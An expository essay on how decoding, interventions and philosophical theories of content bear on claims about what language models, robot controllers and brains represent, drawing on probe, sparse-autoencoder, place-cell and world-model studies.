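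Qwen3-VL-8B, a third such model, shows the opposite mismatch, in which a direction that decodes poorly has a large effect on performance. At layer 8, the direction separating text from images distinguished navigation from logic questions with only 54.0 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent. But erasing the text-image direction at that layer lowered accuracy on a spatial task about colored objects by 75.7 points and left accuracy on a logic task almost unchanged. A researcher who erased only the directions that decoded best would have missed this effect.

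Tiwari and colleagues started with a probe for truth whose direction was already known to influence a model's answers, and asked which parts of it were responsible. The model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had to label factual statements "True" or "False" after an instruction to answer wrongly.

To separate the parts, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, or *features*, with most weights at zero. They ranked its 16,384 features first by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and then by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

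Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer to 13.0 percent of the statements, and removing 54 changed 26.9 percent. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6.1 percent, and removing random features changed 1.0 percent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output the most. The model still answered every statement with "True" or "False", so it had not broken down.

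Part of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the same answers they then measured. The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, where shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. Another reason for the gap is that a feature can match the probe's direction but rarely be active, so removing it does little. When the researchers selected features by their contribution to the probe's output, removing 16 of them changed 17.6 percent of answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, and combining them with the activations gives a better one.

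In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. The removal made the model less likely to say "True" rather than more honest, as one would expect after it lost evidence for that answer.

### A robot's estimate of its progress

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define three standards for such claims and apply them to π<sub>0.5</sub>, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. They decode the fraction of the task remaining.

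- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe predicts the property on new data of the kind used to fit it.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe also gives the right answer after a deliberate change to whatever the property depends on, such as the instruction.
- **Steerability.** Changing the activations so that the probe returns a new value makes the robot act as if the property really had that value.

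A probe on the first layer of the language model inside π<sub>0.5</sub> explained 95 percent of the variance in remaining time, so remaining time was weakly decodable. But when the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same video of an arm moving a pear, the probe's output hardly changed, which showed that it was tracking the arm's actions regardless of the instruction.

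Bhardwaj and colleagues then fitted a probe to a later layer, using examples with mismatched instructions labeled "no progress". The new probe did respond to the instruction, though it explained only 33 percent of the variance on ordinary examples. They count this as strong decodability, but the result is weaker than their definition suggests, because the probe had been trained on mismatched instructions and might only detect that the instruction and the video disagree.

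To test steering, the researchers shifted the activations so that the first-layer probe indicated the task was 20 percent further along. Probes on the later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers conclude that progress can be decoded but not steered.

This is weak evidence that the robot doesn't use its estimate of its progress. The steering used the probe that had failed the instruction test, and the change had disappeared by the next layer, so the later layers never received a different estimate. The comparison was also too demanding, because the arm is in a different place later in the task, and a robot that estimated it was nearly finished would still have to move from where its arm was.

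### Activating place cells in mice

Brains are harder to change precisely, but researchers can now use light to activate neurons chosen for what they respond to. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-meter virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended. The mice's neurons contained two added proteins, one that glowed when the neuron was active and one that let light activate the neuron.

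In each session, the researchers recorded about 600 neurons and identified the place cells, around 140 on average. They then activated a chosen group for one second as the mouse passed the middle of the track, before it reached the reward zone. About 14 of the targeted cells responded.

When light activated cells that normally fire in the reward zone, the mice licked more at the point of stimulation, as if they had already reached the zone. Activating cells that normally fire at the start of the track did not increase licking, nor did activating neurons that were not place cells, even though more neurons responded in that condition. The increase was larger in sessions where more reward-zone cells responded, but it did not depend on the total number of neurons activated. The light evoked less activity in each cell than the mouse's movement through that cell's usual location did, so the cells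 stayed within their normal range.

By contrast, when the researchers activated start-zone cells in the middle of the track, mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as if they thought they still had some way to go.

The result is strong for so few neurons, but location is not the only explanation. Reward-zone cells normally fire while a mouse is slowing down and licking, and start-zone cells while it is running fast and not licking. Activating these cells might trigger an expectation of reward, or the mouse's habitual behavior in each place, rather than a belief about where it is. The light probably also activated some neurons outside the plane that the microscope could record.

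Pohl and colleagues describe a similar test of motion perception, a 1990 study in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in the monkey area MT that preferred a particular direction of motion. The monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted toward that direction. Lesions of MT also impair motion perception. In human fMRI, motion was easier to decode from V1 than from MT+, but the stimulation and lesion results are much better evidence than decoding that MT is involved in perceiving it.

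### Activity that predicts both the stimulus and the choice

Researchers usually can't stimulate chosen neurons in people, so they look in recordings for signs that the brain uses the information the decoder reads. In 2017 Panzeri and colleagues proposed measuring *intersection information*, the information that the stimulus, the neural activity and the behavior have in common.

Activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice without carrying any intersection information. Suppose a person eats an apple whenever they are hungry, regardless of its ripeness. Activity in a brain area where some neurons track ripeness and others track hunger would predict both how ripe the apple is and whether the person will eat it. But the neurons that carry information about ripeness carry none about the choice, so the intersection information is zero.

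A positive value still doesn't prove that the system uses the activity, since an area that only receives spillover from a ripeness response would have one too. Presenting the same stimulus many times helps, because differences between trials then can't come from the stimulus. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment with a picture of a rotating cylinder that people and monkeys can see as turning either way. Activity in area MT predicted which direction a monkey would report, even though the picture was the same each time.

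The activity of single V1 neurons can predict which orientation a monkey will report even when the stimulus contains no orientation. Pohl and colleagues take this to suggest that random variation in V1 causes the reports. But they also cite an experiment in which activity related to a person's choice traveled back from motor areas to early visual areas. An early visual area might therefore predict a choice partly because the brain has already begun to make it.

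### Scoring an experiment

Pohl and colleagues organize the evidence for neural representation around four properties. Sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about the stimulus that the activity removes, is what decoding measures, and functionality is what interventions test. The other two are

specificity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*r*)

invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) / H(*r* | *s*)

where *s* is the property of interest, *r* the activity and *n* some other property. Specificity is the share of the variation in the activity that *s* accounts for. Invariance is high if *n* makes no further difference to the activity once we know *s*.

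Suppose the activity comes from two neurons that each either fire or stay silent. The first fires for ripe apples and the second for red ones, and the experimenter has made color independent of ripeness. The activity reveals ripeness perfectly, so its sensitivity is 1. Ripeness accounts for only one of the activity's two bits, so its specificity is one half. The other bit depends entirely on color, so the activity's invariance to color is 0. If the second neuron fired at random instead, specificity would still be one half but invariance would be 1.

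Disputes about representation often concern invariance. For example, interventions support the claim that the parietal cortex processes the number of items in a display, but in some studies its responses also depend on the items' size, so it may represent number or some mixture of number and size.

Harding proposes three criteria for artificial networks, and an experiment to test each.

1. **Information.** A probe can successfully decode the property from the activations.
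2. **Use.** Removing the information makes the network's output worse. If *a* is the change to the activations and *g* a probe for the property, the change must satisfy H(*g*(*a*(**h**))) > H(*g*(**h**)), so that the probe's output becomes less certain.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. In such a case, changing them so that probes return the true value should improve the output.

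For instance, BERT might misclassify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has parsed "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change the activations so that probes return "noun" for that word, then check whether BERT classifies the sentence as grammatical.

The later network layers don't contain the researcher's probe, so Harding requires the inequality to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for what those layers do. Probes for all other properties should return nearly the same answers as before. Real experiments can only approximate this, and Harding leaves open how to decide which probes are plausible.

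*Representation in large language models* (2025) has requirements for information and use similar to Harding's but leaves out misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything by itself. A walker may misread a map twice and still arrive, or read it correctly and trip. The paper also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which suits the analysis of a particular network but not a general theory.

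The place-cell experiment does well on some of these criteria and leaves others open.

| Criterion | Result of the place-cell experiment |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or information | Met. The cells fired at particular places on the track. |
| Specificity | Not measured. Place cells can also respond to objects, time and reward. |
| Invariance | Not tested. The reward stayed in the same zone, so place and reward went together. |
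| Functionality, or use | Strong evidence. Different cells changed behavior in different ways, and each change suited the place where the cells normally fire. |
| Misrepresentation | Partial evidence. The mice acted as if they were somewhere else, but the researchers caused the error and did not correct a natural one. |

The evidence is weakest on invariance to reward, meaning whether the cells represent a place regardless of whether it is rewarded. A follow-up could move the reward to another part of the track and let the mice learn the new zone. If cells that still fire at the old zone no longer cause licking when light activates them, the mouse would be treating their activity as information about a place. If the cells that cause licking always fire wherever the reward is, they are more likely to represent the reward. Pohl and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which some place cells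 followed rewards or landmarks and others did not, so some cells could represent places and others rewards.

### When an intervention changes nothing

Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. Suppose two neurons fire when an apple is ripe, and a person eats the apple if either fires. Silencing either neuron alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither is used, although silencing both would stop the person from eating ripe apples. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about erasing a direction in a language model, because the model may have other copies of the information or another way to reach the answer.

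The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one direction at layer 8 lowered performance by 75.7 points, but strengthening it at the same layer changed no task by more than 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that the model already uses the direction as fully as it can. If they had only strengthened the direction, they would have missed the effect of removing it, which was one of the largest in their study.

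A null result means more if the intervention would probably have changed behavior had the system been using the information. Researchers can check this by fitting new probes after the intervention, at the same layer and at later ones. If the new probes still recover the old value, the intervention was incomplete, as in the robot experiment. Researchers can also apply the same method to a property that the system is known to use. If that changes behavior, a null result for the property in question is better evidence that the system does not use it.

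Appeals to redundancy need limits too, because someone could always propose another undiscovered copy. The claim that a system has a backup is testable if it specifies where the backup is. Changing both copies together should then alter behavior as the decoded content predicts, even though changing either one alone does not.

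## Deciding what is represented: success, training and the observer

Suppose a researcher can decode the signal that a passing fly evokes in a frog's visual system, and can make the frog's tongue shoot out by stimulating the neurons that carry that signal. This shows that the frog uses the signal, but not whether the signal represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving objects. The flies that triggered it were all three, and we would expect the same flick of the tongue whichever one the signal represents.

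### Success as the tie-breaker

In the 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea offered a way to choose among the things a state corresponds to. As Williams explains the account, the state represents whichever of them explains the system's success at its tasks. Shea identifies those tasks from the system's history rather than simply choosing them. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behavior that produces them. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or an individual's survival, as when eating keeps an animal alive to hunt again.

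Frogs snap at small black flying things because, for their ancestors, those things were mostly food. If they had mostly been specks of soot, the habit would not have lasted. So the signal is about food, and a frog that swallows soot has failed, even though the soot was small, black and flying. The account has more trouble choosing between "food" and "fly", because the objects that fed the frog's ancestors were both.

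This is close to Millikan's view that a signal's content depends on what its consumer needs to do its job. Millikan also requires signals to mirror what they represent, and treats that correspondence as the basic relation between them. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, replies that correspondences are too easy to find, as Newman's objection shows, and that function alone therefore fixes content.

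In the honeybee's dance, the angle between the dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. If we instead paired each dance with a direction 40 degrees further round, turning the dance by 10 degrees would still correspond to turning the direction by 10 degrees, so the structure alone can't show which pairing is right. The actual pairing is right because bees that followed it found nectar. Once function has selected the pairing, the structure extends it to new cases, so a dance at 84 degrees has a meaning even if no bee has danced at exactly that angle.

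### Sensitivity and relevance

Williams divides the requirement that a system exploit a correspondence into two parts. The system's processing must be *causally sensitive* to the internal relation, and the match between that relation and the world must be *relevant to the system's success*.

Slight differences in hue between neurons fail the test of sensitivity, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Someone could pair neurons with landmarks so that a redder neuron always goes with a more northerly landmark, but the neurons' colors still wouldn't represent the landmarks' positions.

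A relation between activity patterns can affect processing when what it matches in the world is irrelevant to explaining what the system does. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the distances between the patterns affect what the frog does, the match does not help explain how it catches flies.

In one experiment, adding the vector that led from Poland to Warsaw often led from China to Beijing as well. Williams cites this as evidence that language models can be sensitive to relations between activations. The result does not establish relevance, because the relation between the vectors might match facts about governments or only patterns in how people write about them.

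### The octopus and the capital of Poland

A model trained only on text seems to have no way to represent anything but text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word to one.

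Structural correspondence doesn't by itself settle what a model represents. A model's activations can mirror colors or places it has never perceived, but the word patterns in its training text mirror them too. People use "turquoise" and "blue" in similar contexts because the colors are similar, so a model that tracked only those contexts would end up with activations that mirrored the colors as a side effect. This rival explanation fits the finding that FastText, an older method, matched the structure of color almost as well as BERT did.

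Williams separates the two explanations with an imaginary case. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it, so most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that nobody has retrained also goes on answering "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

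On Shea's account, a model's training determines its task. Next-token training adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicted the next piece of text, so predicting a common falsehood counts as correct whenever the writer wrote it. Williams therefore concludes that a model trained only in this way has the task of producing probable text.

Many models are trained further on human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the first model. If the raters want honest and helpful answers, they can reject an answer because it is false. Williams argues that this can give a model the task of answering truthfully, so "Warsaw" would become an error.

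That conclusion depends on the raters. A rater who had not heard about the move would still prefer "Warsaw", so one could argue that training teaches the model to say what raters believe. Williams could reply that the raters' beliefs about capitals were mostly true because they had learned the facts, so the facts help explain the model's behavior. This reply is weaker when most raters make the same mistake.

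Even when we know a model's task, its internal states may represent something else. A model that only has to predict text might first identify a country's real capital, then change the answer if the passage seems to be by someone who is bad at geography. Or it might go straight from the country's name to the city name that usually appears with it. Williams proposes testing this with countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned alongside them. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the model's activations to match either the true capitals or word use more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Performance would be measured by how well the model predicts text if it was trained only on text, or by how accurate its answers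 are if it was trained on ratings.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues did part of this with two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude, then moved each city's activations toward or away from the ones the probe associated with its true location. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers against the facts, although both models had learned only to predict text. They also did not test a rival adjustment based on word use, so the result does not show that the correspondence with geography was what mattered.

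### Giving the model a new task

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to see how it generalizes from a few examples of something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another.

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input to a state. In Othello, for example, the state reached by a list of moves is the resulting board.
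2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state. Each board gets a 0 or a 1 at random, and every list of moves leading to that board gets the same label.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Write φ(*x*) for the state of input *x* and *m*(*x*) for the answer after the extra training. The probe measures

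respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly but not distinguish between states at all.

On the probe, a transformer whose preferred Othello move was legal 99.9 percent of the time scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An identical network never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the transformer generalize by board. The transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves but 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves, so to some extent it was grouping boards by which moves could come next.

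*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this grouping to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for the next move. It attributes the model's coherent representation of the rest of the board to two other influences. The model computes some things early because later predictions will need them, and it uses the same weights at every position in the game.

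The model may still use the board despite its low scores. When Li and colleagues changed the decoded board in a similar model, the legal moves it predicted changed to match. In Vafa and colleagues' own transfer tests, their Othello-trained transformer learned to identify which color had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained network. Random labels are also an odd test of understanding, because a person who knew Othello well might not guess that arbitrary 0s and 1s depended on the board.

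In a physics experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

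In a larger test, they trained the model on force strengths from thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law has the form

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the labels contained enough information.

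### Why the planets' forces were missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely cause in how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The token embeddings were random at first, so the model had no information about which bins were neighbors. After training, a linear probe of the embeddings explained only 86 percent of the variance in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. Without accurate distances, a model will have difficulty computing a force that depends on distance.

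Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers. During training, they added noise to past positions to make the model robust to small errors in its own predictions. They then varied how many past positions it received, and used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and the shape of its orbit.

| Positions visible to the model | *R*² for force | *R*² for the orbit's shape |
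|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's location and velocity, and Newton's laws then determine where it goes next. With 100 positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. The model given more positions also made better predictions.

These results come from probes, so they do not show that either model uses the quantities found in it. But they suggest another reading of the original failure, that a model without Newton's forces may still represent something about planets. If it succeeds by tracking the shape of each orbit, on Shea's account its activations represent that shape. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test world models that somebody has already proposed.

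Success can also come from somewhere other than the internal model that researchers have in mind. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied programs that learn to control simple simulated objects, such as a pole on a moving cart. The programs also learn to predict how their own internal states will change. If *z*<sub>t</sub> is the state at time *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> the action, the prediction function *g* should satisfy

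*g*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = *z*<sub>t+1</sub>

where *z*<sub>t+1</sub> is the state that the next observation actually produces. Different physical situations should also produce different internal states.

Some programs earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one program, TD-MPC2, that were trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned its actions using only its predictions. When the program had learned from images, its performance on the pendulum and cart tasks dropped sharply, so the removed parts had been making up for bad predictions.

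A probe that decodes a system's current state may not reveal errors in its predictions. In a controlled test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a planner's predictions but left its encoding of the current state intact. Decoding of the current state stayed perfect, but the planner's rewards fell. Researchers who claim that a system models how the world changes therefore also need to test whether its predictions are accurate and whether its success depends on them.

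### Content as the observer's gloss

Shea's account treats content as a fact about a system and its history, but the philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. As Richmond describes Egan's view, a scientific theory of a brain area specifies in mathematical terms what the area computes. Saying that the area represents faces is a "gloss" on that theory, which helps people communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. On this view, we could describe the frog's signal as representing "food" when studying the frog's diet and "small, dark, moving object" when studying its eyes, without having to choose one as the only correct description.

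Critics say this position is unstable. If representation is only a gloss, Egan seems to agree with those who say brains don't represent anything. But if facts about the brain determine which glosses are acceptable, a realist can include those facts in a definition of representation.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, though their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret *any* good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Their theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

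Let *x* be the regulator's state and *y* the environment's. The observer first decides which combinations (*x*, *y*) are acceptable. The regulator is good if, among these, there is a non-empty set *R* of combinations that the whole system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then say that a regulator in state *x* believes the environment is in one of the states

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

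A thermostat is set to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and does not switch it at 20. In normal operation, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees and off only at 20 or 21.

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After another minute of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. The evidence would support a more precise belief, but this one still includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined in this way always update consistently with what the regulator does and senses, and imply that the regulator is meeting its goal.

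This is stricter than letting any readout determine what a state represents, because the beliefs have to change in a reasonable way. But it is still easy to satisfy. Virgo and colleagues point out that even a doorstop qualifies, because it has only one state and the observer can give it a single belief that never changes. They call this model trivial, but do not yet offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

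The observer also has to choose where the regulator ends and its environment begins, what the regulator is supposed to achieve, and which set *R* to use. Different choices can give the same thermostat different beliefs, but they have to fit the system's actual behavior.

### A realist reply

Richmond agrees with Egan that explaining the brain does not require a definition of representation, but denies that lacking one makes the explanations less real. An ecologist can truthfully say that a decline in trees changed the number of fish in a region, even though biologists have no strict definition of "tree" or "fish". Neuroscientists can likewise make true claims about the causes of behavior by describing brain activity in terms of the outside world.

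Claims about what a brain region represents can be wrong. The fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, may represent faces or some broader category. Richmond treats this as a dispute about which tasks the region contributes to and which features of the world accurately model how it works. If the region also helps people distinguish other kinds of objects, a model based only on faces will make bad predictions. When someone sees a face in an electrical outlet, researchers can call this a misrepresentation because it departs from the successful recognition they are trying to explain.

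Suppose a linear probe reconstructs a map of Europe from a language model's activations, and changing the map changes the capitals the model names. Williams would ask whether the map's match with Europe or with word use better explains the model's success. For Egan, "map of Europe" could be the right description for someone using the model as an atlas, and "map of word use" for a linguist. An observer following Virgo and colleagues would first have to say what the model is supposed to achieve. Richmond would prefer whichever description more accurately explains how the model works, including in cases like Sydney and Canberra.

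Williams and Richmond could agree on which experiments to run and still disagree about the results. Two models could have exactly the same weights even though one was produced by next-token training alone and the other by training that included human ratings. If Poland moved its capital and both models still answered "Warsaw", Williams's view would imply that only the model trained on ratings had made an error. Richmond's account would give no reason to treat the models differently, because the same processes produce both answers. No probe or intervention could settle the disagreement, since it would give the same result in both models. On Williams's view, deciding whether an answer is a mistake therefore requires examining how the model was trained as well as what is in its activations.
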